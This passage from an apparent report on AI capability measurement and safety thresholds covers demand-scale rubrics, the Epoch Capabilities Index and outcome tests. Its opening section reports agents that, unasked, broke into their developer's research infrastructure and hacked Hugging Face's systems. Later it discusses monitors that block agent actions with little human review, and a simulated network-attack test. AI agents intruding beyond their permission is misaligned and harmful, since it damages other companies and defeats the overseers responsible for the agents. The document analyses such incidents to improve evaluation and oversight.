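### The Hugging Face incident

Calling a system an "intern" also implies that it will behave like one, and employers expect interns not to break into other companies' computers. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

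OpenAI does not state in its September account what level of cyber capability it had assigned before the incident to the models involved. On 7 August, 18 days after it shut down the affected service, it tightened restrictions on Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical cyber capabilities". It is unclear from the account whether the earlier level was too low or whether the preliminary evidence came from the incident.

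The incident required the ability to break into a system, a disposition to do so unasked, and an environment that allowed it. Even an accurate capability level would have described only the ability. That may be enough for a misuse threshold, because the human attacker supplies the intention, but it doesn't show whether an agent working inside a company will use the ability without permission.

Employers have other evidence about a person's disposition. A professional security tester has usually worked for years under contracts that specify which systems are off limits, and could lose a career or go to prison for violating them. An "expert-level" rating in hacking is not evidence of such restraint in a model, because a model can acquire the skill without that history.

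OpenAI's response dealt with disposition and environment as well as ability. The company paused some training for two weeks, made its research environments more secure and expanded its monitoring. It now also requires stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model acts as its developers intend. METR's *Featured Research* lists a separate investigation, published on 26 August, into the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

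The August restrictions, by contrast, applied to one model because of its capabilities. In the following week, compute for Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Shifting work to other models is reasonable if they can do less damage, but it doesn't fix the problem if they share the disposition that led to the incident.

### Who reports, and out of how many

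Field evidence can narrow the evaluation gap only if outsiders can check how companies collected it. Most of the figures above come from the developers. OpenAI chose which measures of its intern to publish, and Anthropic built its index from internal messages and documents. Developers have reason to exaggerate progress to attract investors, and to understate it to avoid the obligations that come with crossing a threshold.

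An outside review only partly solves the problem. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited METR to examine its data but had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

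The cases that become public are also unusual. The Hugging Face incident is well known because it was serious and affected another company. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and planned to publish more. Without knowing how much work the models did, readers can't tell whether six is a lot. Reported successes have the same problem, since, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

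Anthropic has published one rate with a denominator. In August, its monitoring system examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. But a blocked action isn't necessarily harmful, and the figure excludes harmful actions the monitor missed. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of them.

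Even a very low rate of serious harm can matter when a developer runs many agents. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful on one day in 100,000. A person with that rate would go 400 working years between such acts on average, and employers would probably consider them trustworthy. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, so the same rate would produce about two such acts a week. To test whether a capability level predicts conduct, researchers would need to know which level the developer had assigned before each incident and how many agent-days at that level had passed without one.

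## Demand scales: rating the task instead of comparing with people

The evidence so far compares models with people, using people's exam scores, their working time, what they achieve with AI or the jobs they do. Another approach is to rate tasks by the abilities they require and describe a model by the tasks it can handle. A demand level is a rating, on a fixed rubric, of how much of one ability a task requires. If these ratings predicted success well enough, a developer would not need to test novices or experts to say how demanding a task its model can handle.

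### Measuring any mind by the complexity of its tasks

The idea is older than language models. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as a weighted sum of how well an agent does in every environment that a computer can simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ (mu) is an environment, and V is the agent's expected reward there. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

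The formula doesn't involve people, but nobody can use it as a test because no general procedure can find the shortest program. The result also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg later co-wrote the Levels of AGI scheme, which went back to comparing systems with people.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, spent many years on a more usable version, which he set out in his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. He proposed testing people, animals and machines on tasks whose difficulty follows from the computation needed to solve them. Test makers can calculate this difficulty for letter series or small artificial worlds that they generate themselves, but not for a question about contract law or a contaminated cell culture, so the approach never covered most of the work people want AI to do.

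### Rubrics, ratings and success curves

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace the calculation with a rating. They call their set of rated test items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Hernández-Orallo is a co-author, and Zhou also led the 2024 study, described earlier, of models that fail easy questions.

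The method uses 18 rubrics. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums require no more mathematics than one, but someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

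Each rubric has levels from 0, where the task does not need the ability, to 5+, with three example tasks per level. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest the test might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. A person took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one rubric, so people would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items for each rubric, with three people per item, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. On an index where 0 means random ratings and 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their consensus.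 This shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as these authors do, but it doesn't show whether outsiders would apply them the same way.

The model then attempts every item. For each dimension, the researchers keep only the items where no other dimension has a higher level, so that the dimension being measured is probably the main obstacle. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a curve, and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

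Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected items correctly. If the researchers had included 500 copies of every level 5 item, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would not have changed. An ability depends less on the mix of easy and hard questions than a benchmark score does.

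Like METR's 50% time horizon, a model's ability does not show how reliable the model is on easier tasks. It is also uncertain for strong models, because the battery has few items at level 5 and the best models had abilities above 5 on some dimensions. To make every curve fall eventually, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. Any ability above 5 therefore depends partly on that choice.

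### Predicting a failure and naming its cause

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison of abilities and demands with four dimensions:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The profile predicts that the model will fail because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would suggest that it will succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25. The profile also shows that the model could succeed if its second ability improved or if someone simplified that part of the task. Even a well-measured expert baseline would not give an evaluator this information.

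"Fail" means only that success is unlikely. With a discrimination of 1, as in the clockmaking exam described earlier, a model two levels short on the only ability that matters would still succeed 12% of the time.

The same ratings can show what an exam tests. One of the 20 benchmarks, a set of civil service exam questions, is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also makes considerable demands on almost every other dimension. A low score could therefore come from a weakness unrelated to logic.

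The researchers predicted results on new items with a random forest, a statistical predictor that combines many decision trees, rather than by subtracting demands from abilities as in the example. They trained it on each model's past successes and failures, using the 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess as inputs. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question: a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and a language model further trained on the task.

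In the table, the first number in each cell is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
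|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84; 0.01 | 0.81; 0.03 | 0.84; 0.04 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81; 0.02 | 0.74; 0.05 | 0.79; 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75; 0.04 | 0.48; 0.11 | 0.69; 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, demand levels were about as good as the trained language model at distinguishing successes from failures. Their advantage grew as the items became less familiar, as it should for a general scale. Once the ratings existed, training the predictor for one model took four seconds, while training the language model took 300 hours on a single graphics processor.

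Demand levels had a much smaller advantage for the most accurate of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, than on average, which matters for safety thresholds. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the score for o1 was 0.710 with demand levels and 0.704 with the trained language model. The success rates predicted from demand levels were still much closer to the actual ones (a gap of 0.015 compared with 0.095). Zhou and colleagues think predictions got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks mainly because the training items covered too few combinations of demands. They also cite a shortage of items hard enough to make the best models fail. Developers have since replaced all 15 models with stronger ones, which probably makes that shortage worse.

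### Later versions and an extension to tendencies

*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. In the supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also tried two other language models as raters and examined 20 more benchmarks that researchers had used in debates over whether models can reason. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), describes a battery the same size as the original.

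Other researchers have extended the rubrics from abilities to propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. More ability never hurts in the standard formula, but a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each task a lower limit L and an upper limit U. A model with tendency θ is likely to succeed if θ is between them:

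P(success) = A / [(1 + exp(−a(θ − L))) × (1 + exp(−a(U − θ)))]

Here a sets how sharply success falls near the limits, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. In one example, a model that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains $200, the model can have a fairly strong preference for red and still choose correctly.

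Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies: colour preference, appetite for risk, extraversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with abilities predicted success better than using either alone. Similar scales could help evaluators measure the kind of disposition involved in the Hugging Face incident, but the study didn't test willingness to break rules, which would need its own rubric and tests.

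### Eight-dimension profiles and workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026), by some of the same researchers, compares AI profiles with the work people do. The study began with a different list of 18 abilities, including several kinds of memory. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated nearly 20,000 benchmark items on all 18. Their ratings hardly agreed on attention or on remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both. Ratings for many of the other 16 rose and fell together, because difficult items tend to require several abilities at once, and the researchers merged them into eight.

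They then estimated profiles for six systems from Google and OpenAI, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates are on the same scale as the demand levels. Five of the eight show the pattern:

| Dimension | Average estimated ability | Success on items that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social understanding | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
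| Keeping track of objects that are out of sight | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The estimates differ far more than the success rates do, so most of the apparent unevenness comes from how the statistical model divides credit for each success among the dimensions. The 5.59 for factual memory is an extrapolation, because it is higher than any demand in the battery, which had no items at level 5. The two lowest estimates in the table are also for two of the three dimensions that were hardest for the model to separate from the others. The general pattern of strong knowledge and weak planning is plausible, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

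The estimates also depend on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise between averaging and letting the weakest ability decide. If m₁ to mₙ are the differences between ability and demand on the n dimensions a task requires, they combine them as:

z = α − ln[(exp(−m₁) + … + exp(−mₙ)) / n]

The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and α is a constant shared by all the systems. In the earlier four-dimension example, the task requires only the second and third abilities, where the differences are −2 and +3. With α = 0, this rule gives a 21% chance of success. Averaging the two differences gives 62%, and using only the weakest ability gives 12%. The averaging rule would change Zhou and colleagues' standard example of a predicted failure into a predicted success.

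Prunty and colleagues chose the rule by testing it on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they knew. The estimated strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. But they used the same rule to simulate the agents and to analyse them. As they acknowledge, the test shows that the calculation works if the rule is right, but not that real AI systems follow the rule.

On the workplace side, 410 employees in six kinds of job chose their five most important activities. For each activity, they picked the five abilities it needed most and divided 100 points among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport. The ranking of systems hardly changed between activities because employees weighted the abilities similarly for most of them, with planning, memory and language near the top.

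These scores compare systems but do not predict whether any of them can do the work, because the employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work demands. A clockmaker might call planning the most important part of a repair that needs only simple planning, and might not mention spotting a bent gear tooth, which a model may be unable to do. Prunty and colleagues suspect that employees overlooked abilities such as spatial reasoning because people use them without noticing. Asking workers what a job requires can therefore miss the weaknesses that make an AI's abilities uneven.

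### How independent the scales are from people

Demand scales let an evaluator measure a new model's abilities without recruiting experts, and the result doesn't change when other people or models take the test. But people still influence what the scales measure. The general abilities in ADeLe come from research on human intelligence, animal behaviour and AI. Zhou and colleagues wanted dimensions that people could understand, and they write in the supplement that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden".

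The levels refer to people more directly. Zhou and colleagues first matched the knowledge levels to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. They noticed that each step up made a correct answer about ten times as rare, and adopted this as a rule of thumb for every scale. A question belongs at level l if a random group of 10ˡ people would include someone who can answer it at least 95% of the time, while a group a tenth of that size would not. If p is the share of people who can answer, the condition for a group of n people is:

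1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

For level 4, n is 10,000 and p must be at least about 0.03%, so between roughly three and 30 people in 10,000 can answer a level 4 question. This measure of difficulty is human-normed, although it comes from judgement and education statistics instead of test results. The scale for how long a task takes is also human-normed, because it uses the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, as METR does.

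The rule is hard to apply consistently. Most children can pass the Sally-Anne test by about age five, so it should be at level 1 or lower for understanding other minds, not level 4. The rule also cannot extend far beyond its current range. Zhou and colleagues propose adding levels up to 10+ as models improve, but level 10 would refer to a group of ten billion people, more than are alive.

Even with poor human anchors, the ratings could still be useful for prediction if models fail more often at higher levels. But the anchors are also supposed to make level 4 in one dimension comparable to level 4 in another, and ADeLe uses that comparison when it selects the items for each success curve. Prunty and colleagues also considered the proportion of people with an ability when they wrote their levels, but they don't claim that the levels match fixed proportions or that equal levels mean the same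 thing across abilities.

### Writing a threshold as a demand profile

A developer could, in principle, write a threshold as the demand profile of a harmful task and act when a model's abilities come close to it. The developer would have to define "close", because a model whose ability equals the demand already succeeds about half the time. The threshold would depend on the steepness of the model's success curve, called its discrimination, as well as on the model's ability. Suppose the clock authority tolerates only a 10% chance of a successful repair, and a repair depends on one ability at level 4. The authority would have to act when the model's ability reaches about level 1.8 if the discrimination is 1, or about level 3.3 if the discrimination is 3.

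Such a threshold could be easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic kept its list of worrying weapons capabilities confidential, but an attacker would learn very little from a profile such as "applied science 5, spatial reasoning 3". A developer could publish the profile, keep the task secret, and let outsiders measure the model's abilities on harmless items. However, predictions based on those items would have to hold for an unfamiliar harmful task. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictions became worse at distinguishing successes from failures, mostly for reasoning models such as o1.

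Someone would also have to rate the harmful task. Zhou and colleagues' human raters sometimes lacked the knowledge to rate very difficult items, so a weapons task would need specialists. A language model may not produce a usable rating. The researchers dropped 0.9% of their items because GPT-4o gave none, in some cases because of OpenAI's moderation filters. A developer can remove the filters from its own model but would still need specialists to check the ratings. Zhou and colleagues leave demands specific to safety for future work.

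The present knowledge scales are also too broad for weapons thresholds. "Natural sciences" includes astronomy and ecology as well as biology and chemistry, so a model that is dangerously strong in virology but weaker elsewhere could have the same level as one with moderate knowledge of every field. A developer would need a separate scale for each field relevant to a threat. The items are also all text, so they don't test manual laboratory work.

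A model's weakness in one dimension may not offer much protection, because tools can supply the missing ability. Prunty and colleagues point out that a program that monitors background events can make up for a model's failure to track objects. They tested models without such tools, so the resulting profiles may understate deployed agents' abilities.

A human partner can fill a gap in the same way. Suppose a clock repair requires level 4 in knowledge, 3 in reasoning and 4 in spatial ability. The model has 5, 4 and 2, and a beginner has 1, 2 and 4. Neither meets all three demands, but together they do, if each can supply the ability the other lacks. An authority that waited for the model's spatial ability to reach 4 would act too late. The threshold should leave out any ability that the expected users already have. In this case that leaves only knowledge and reasoning, and the model already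 exceeds both demands.

Because people and models can't always divide the work this neatly, the authority should rate each step of the repair separately. It would also have to decide what the expected users can do, so the threshold would again depend on the novice's abilities. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people could take selected items from the same battery. The authority could then describe beginners by their measured abilities instead of by a degree or job title.

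## Scales fitted to models and thresholds stated as outcomes

Demand scales still rely on rubrics whose levels refer to people. An evaluator can avoid rubrics by estimating a test's difficulty from AI models' scores on it. The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number for its general ability.

### Fitting ability and difficulty together

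Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the item response formula described earlier, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, called discrimination earlier. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The original data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results connect their benchmarks. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

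The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the public index fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Because of these anchors, a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Suppose that on the raw scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 2.0, GPT-5 is at 3.0 and another model is at 3.2. With Claude fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the other model scores 154, because it is 1.2 times as far above Claude as GPT-5 is. If new results raise GPT-5 to 3.1 on the raw scale, its score stays at 150 and the other model's drops to about 152.

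New results also change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because hardly any model had done well on them yet. Gemini 3 Pro's score is 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* but 153 on a later page, *GPT-5.2*. Epoch has also changed its statistical method since the first version, which may explain some of the difference. A developer that wrote "ECI 160" into a policy would have to name an edition of the index. Otherwise, a model could cross the threshold because of other models' results.

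### What a point means

A score on Epoch AI's scale has no meaning by itself, but Epoch says that comparisons between models are meaningful and that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch scores GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, and the highest score of any model is now 173.

Seventeen points can mean very different gains in practice. Epoch's example is two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last column of the table applies Epoch's formula to Astra's score.

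| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | At ECI 150 | At ECI 167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | 99% |

A point doesn't stand for a fixed amount of work either. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 17 points would multiply the horizon by about 11 (2³·⁴), from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to about 24 hours for Astra. METR can't confirm this with its current tasks, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

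The index tracked METR's horizons well in the range where both worked. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62% across the 18 with enough data.

Small differences between models' scores may be due to chance. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score ran from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the interval covers about half a year of progress.

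### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in actual results. The remaining 19% is partly noise, but some of it follows a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image-based one, where Google's Gemini models did better.

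Such differences can fade. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, though Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations.

These prediction errors reflect only differences between models. A weakness that all models share produces no error, because the fit attributes the low scores to the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose the clock authority gives three models two tests. They score 50%, 73% and 88% on diagnosing faults, and 5%, 12% and 27% on counting gear teeth. Model abilities of 0, 1 and 2, test difficulties of 0 and 3, and slopes of 1 reproduce all six scores, even though most people would find counting teeth much easier than diagnosing faults. A model can therefore fit the index very well and still be extremely jagged by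 human standards.

The index is also a weak measure of abilities that its benchmarks hardly cover. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to create a separate Cyber ECI. Someone who judged a model's hacking skill from its general score would be relying almost entirely on the correlation between hacking and other abilities. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A safety threshold based on the general index could therefore miss a dangerous biology model whose score stays far below the cut-off.

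### One ability or several

Whether a general score is informative about untested abilities depends on how model abilities are related. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between many tests.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three such factors, which were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that this analysis covered only 29 models and fitted the data less well than social scientists usually require. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests. That factor alone fitted the data poorly, so the researchers had to add a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist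 knowledge.

Later studies have also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance, and interpreted this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component explained about half of the variance. A second, borderline component combined skill at long computer tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. Federiakin found one general factor plus smaller links between particular tests.

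The size of the general factor depends heavily on which models a study includes. Suppose that a model's score in each field is the sum of a general ability and an independent ability specific to that field, which has a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 across all models, old and new, the correlation between two fields is:

10² / (10² + 3²) ≈ 0.92

Among the leading models, general ability might vary by only 2 points, and the correlation would drop to 0.31. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. The general factor therefore predicts well how next year's models will compare with today's, but it predicts poorly which of today's leading models is best at virology.

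Epoch's analysis distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

In the deep world, a rise in the index is a warning about dangerous skills that nobody has tested, but in the contingent world, a developer could buy training data that greatly improves a model's virology skills and hardly changes its index.

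Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open how general models' improvements are. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably did not train them on, which suggests some general ability. But developers invest heavily in specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if every improvement carried over to other tasks.

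### Placing people on the scale

Epoch's index has no human scores, but other researchers have tried to add them by treating groups of people as if they were models. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, average people came out as more capable than experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but count as difficult on this scale because AI did badly on them. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests, where they lost points.

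The lab got the expected order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks. Average people then scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54 and experts 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People and AI differ most on the removed benchmarks, so the remaining scale measures ability in technical and scientific work rather than general ability. Most groups also had only two to four scores.

A follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), kept all the benchmarks but estimated four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. It predicted results left out of the fitting much better than a single scale did. The leading models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge, which the researchers attribute more to broad recall than to skill at doing science. On abstract puzzles, six of the ten analysis runs placed the best models between average people and experts, and the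 other four placed them below average people.

The data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. This is reasonable for most of the tests, but it means the order of the human groups was assumed rather than inferred from the data.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, measures AI against human abilities instead. Each of its nine indicators has five levels, with full human equivalence at the top, and the OECD placed the systems it assessed at levels 2 and 3. Such a scale is easy to understand, but it cannot show how far a model exceeds people in one ability.

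### A simulated attack with a definite end

An outcome threshold applies when a system does or causes a particular thing, so it needs no scale of ability. "The Last Ones", a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, could support such a threshold. In it, an AI agent attacks a simulated company network and tries to steal sensitive data from a protected database.

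*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software works. It has standard hacking tools, five separate attempts and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

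Evaluators score the attack by whether the agent reached the data. A person would need an estimated 20 hours for it, but the score would be the same if the true time were 10 hours or 40. By contrast, the same error in the estimate for one of METR's tasks would affect every model's time horizon.

Outcomes can still mislead evaluators about a model with uneven abilities. Suppose an attack's 32 steps must happen in order, and one model has a 97% chance of completing each step. It completes about 20 steps per attempt on average and finishes the whole attack 38% of the time (0.97³²). A second model can reliably do every step except the 21st, which it cannot do at all. It also completes 20 steps per attempt, but it never finishes. An evaluator who counted only finished attacks would consider the second model harmless, although anyone who could do step 21 for it would succeed every time. Evaluators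 should therefore report where each attempt stopped, and restart the agent beyond that point to see how much further it gets.

Five attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that finishes the attack 45% of the time would fail all five attempts in about one test in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%). A threshold based on such a test should specify the number of attempts and the token budget, since a model that fails with ten million tokens might succeed with a hundred million.

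Completing a simulated attack is good evidence that the model can connect many different skills without human help, which separate benchmarks can't show. Whether the attack would succeed against a real company depends on how closely that company's software and defenders resemble the simulation.

### When the outcome comes too late

A threshold based on real harm can trigger only after someone has been harmed. The scientists' red line on cyberattacks, described earlier, would be useless as a warning if a developer waited for serious financial losses. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents had broken into another company. Outcome thresholds for misuse and loss of control therefore have to rely on simulations.

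The pace of AI progress is a different kind of outcome, since a company can act on it before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's research threshold refers to a doubling of that pace, and an index like the ECI is one way to measure it. Anthropic has used its own version in safety evaluations, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial online summary. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says that this version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

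To test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated scores for models that suddenly began to improve twice as fast. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. In simulations without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

If a real doubling occurred in one period out of ten and the method always detected it, 1,000 periods would produce 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones. Fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, alongside other evidence.

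A three-month delay also matters more when progress is fast. If the best score rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, it would gain seven points during the delay, about two fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

An acceleration can go unrecognized for many months. Ho and colleagues date the only one in the real data to April 2024, when the yearly gain on their scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, but they published this finding 20 months later, in December 2025. The increase was 1.95-fold, just below their twofold criterion, so their method would not have counted it as a detection.

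A general index can also miss acceleration in one dangerous field. Epoch scales its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI can show a sudden jump by one model but not a long-term acceleration in hacking ability.

Developers could get earlier warning by testing the abilities that would cause an acceleration. Epoch suggests that a broad set of benchmarks for AI research could be a leading indicator, though it notes that realistic tests are expensive and that the most important research happens inside companies. With these benchmarks, developers would again face the problem of inferring an outcome from test scores.

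### Four kinds of measure compared

| Measure | What it needs | What it predicts | How it fails for an uneven system | Connection to a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-indexed, such as expert-level virology | A human baseline, or a trial with people | What people achieve with the model, if the measure is an uplift trial | Evaluators credit the model with skills that human experts have, or overlook help it can give despite a low score | Names the people who could become dangerous |
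| Demand-based, such as ADeLe | Rubrics, and specialists to rate the harmful task | Success on new tasks whose demands are known | Broad scales hide narrow strengths, and users or tools may fill the gaps | Depends on the rating of the harmful task |
| Model-fitted, such as the ECI | Many models that have taken overlapping tests | Scores on similar benchmarks, and the pace of progress | Shared weaknesses look like difficult tests, and one number hides a spike | None until someone links scores to harm |
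| Outcome, such as a completed network attack | A realistic simulation, or prompt and reliable reporting of real events | Success under similar conditions | One weak step can hide the ability to do all the others | Direct, if the conditions match the real ones |

The model-fitted scale is the easiest to apply to a new model because it uses scores that developers and evaluators already publish. But it has the weakest connection to any particular harm, so it is better for deciding which models need closer testing than for deciding whether a model is safe.

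### Whether risk always leads back to people

Supporters of human-indexed thresholds can object that people are part of every judgement about risk. Attackers decide whether to use a model, defenders try to stop them, and victims bear the harm. A regulator can't tell from an ECI of 167 who could now do something they couldn't do before. In the nine cyber risk models described earlier, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) start from benchmark results, but they have to convert those results into uplift for human attackers to estimate risk.

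The objection is right about risk, but that does not mean a capability scale has to use people as its unit. A bridge engineer needs to know how many people will cross a bridge but measures the strength of its steel in units unrelated to people. Similarly, a developer could measure how far a model gets through a simulated attack, and separately estimate how many people would try such an attack and which steps they could do themselves.

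This separation works best when the model acts alone. Thresholds about helping novices still require a trial with novices because, as the written biology study showed, separate scores for the model and the novices don't reveal how well the two work together.

The success of the network attack may also depend on how quickly human defenders respond, which the 20-hour estimate of a human attacker's working time doesn't measure. If a company's security team needs six hours to notice an intruder and shut down the database, an agent that finishes in two hours will get the data and one that takes 20 hours probably won't, however long a human attacker would need.
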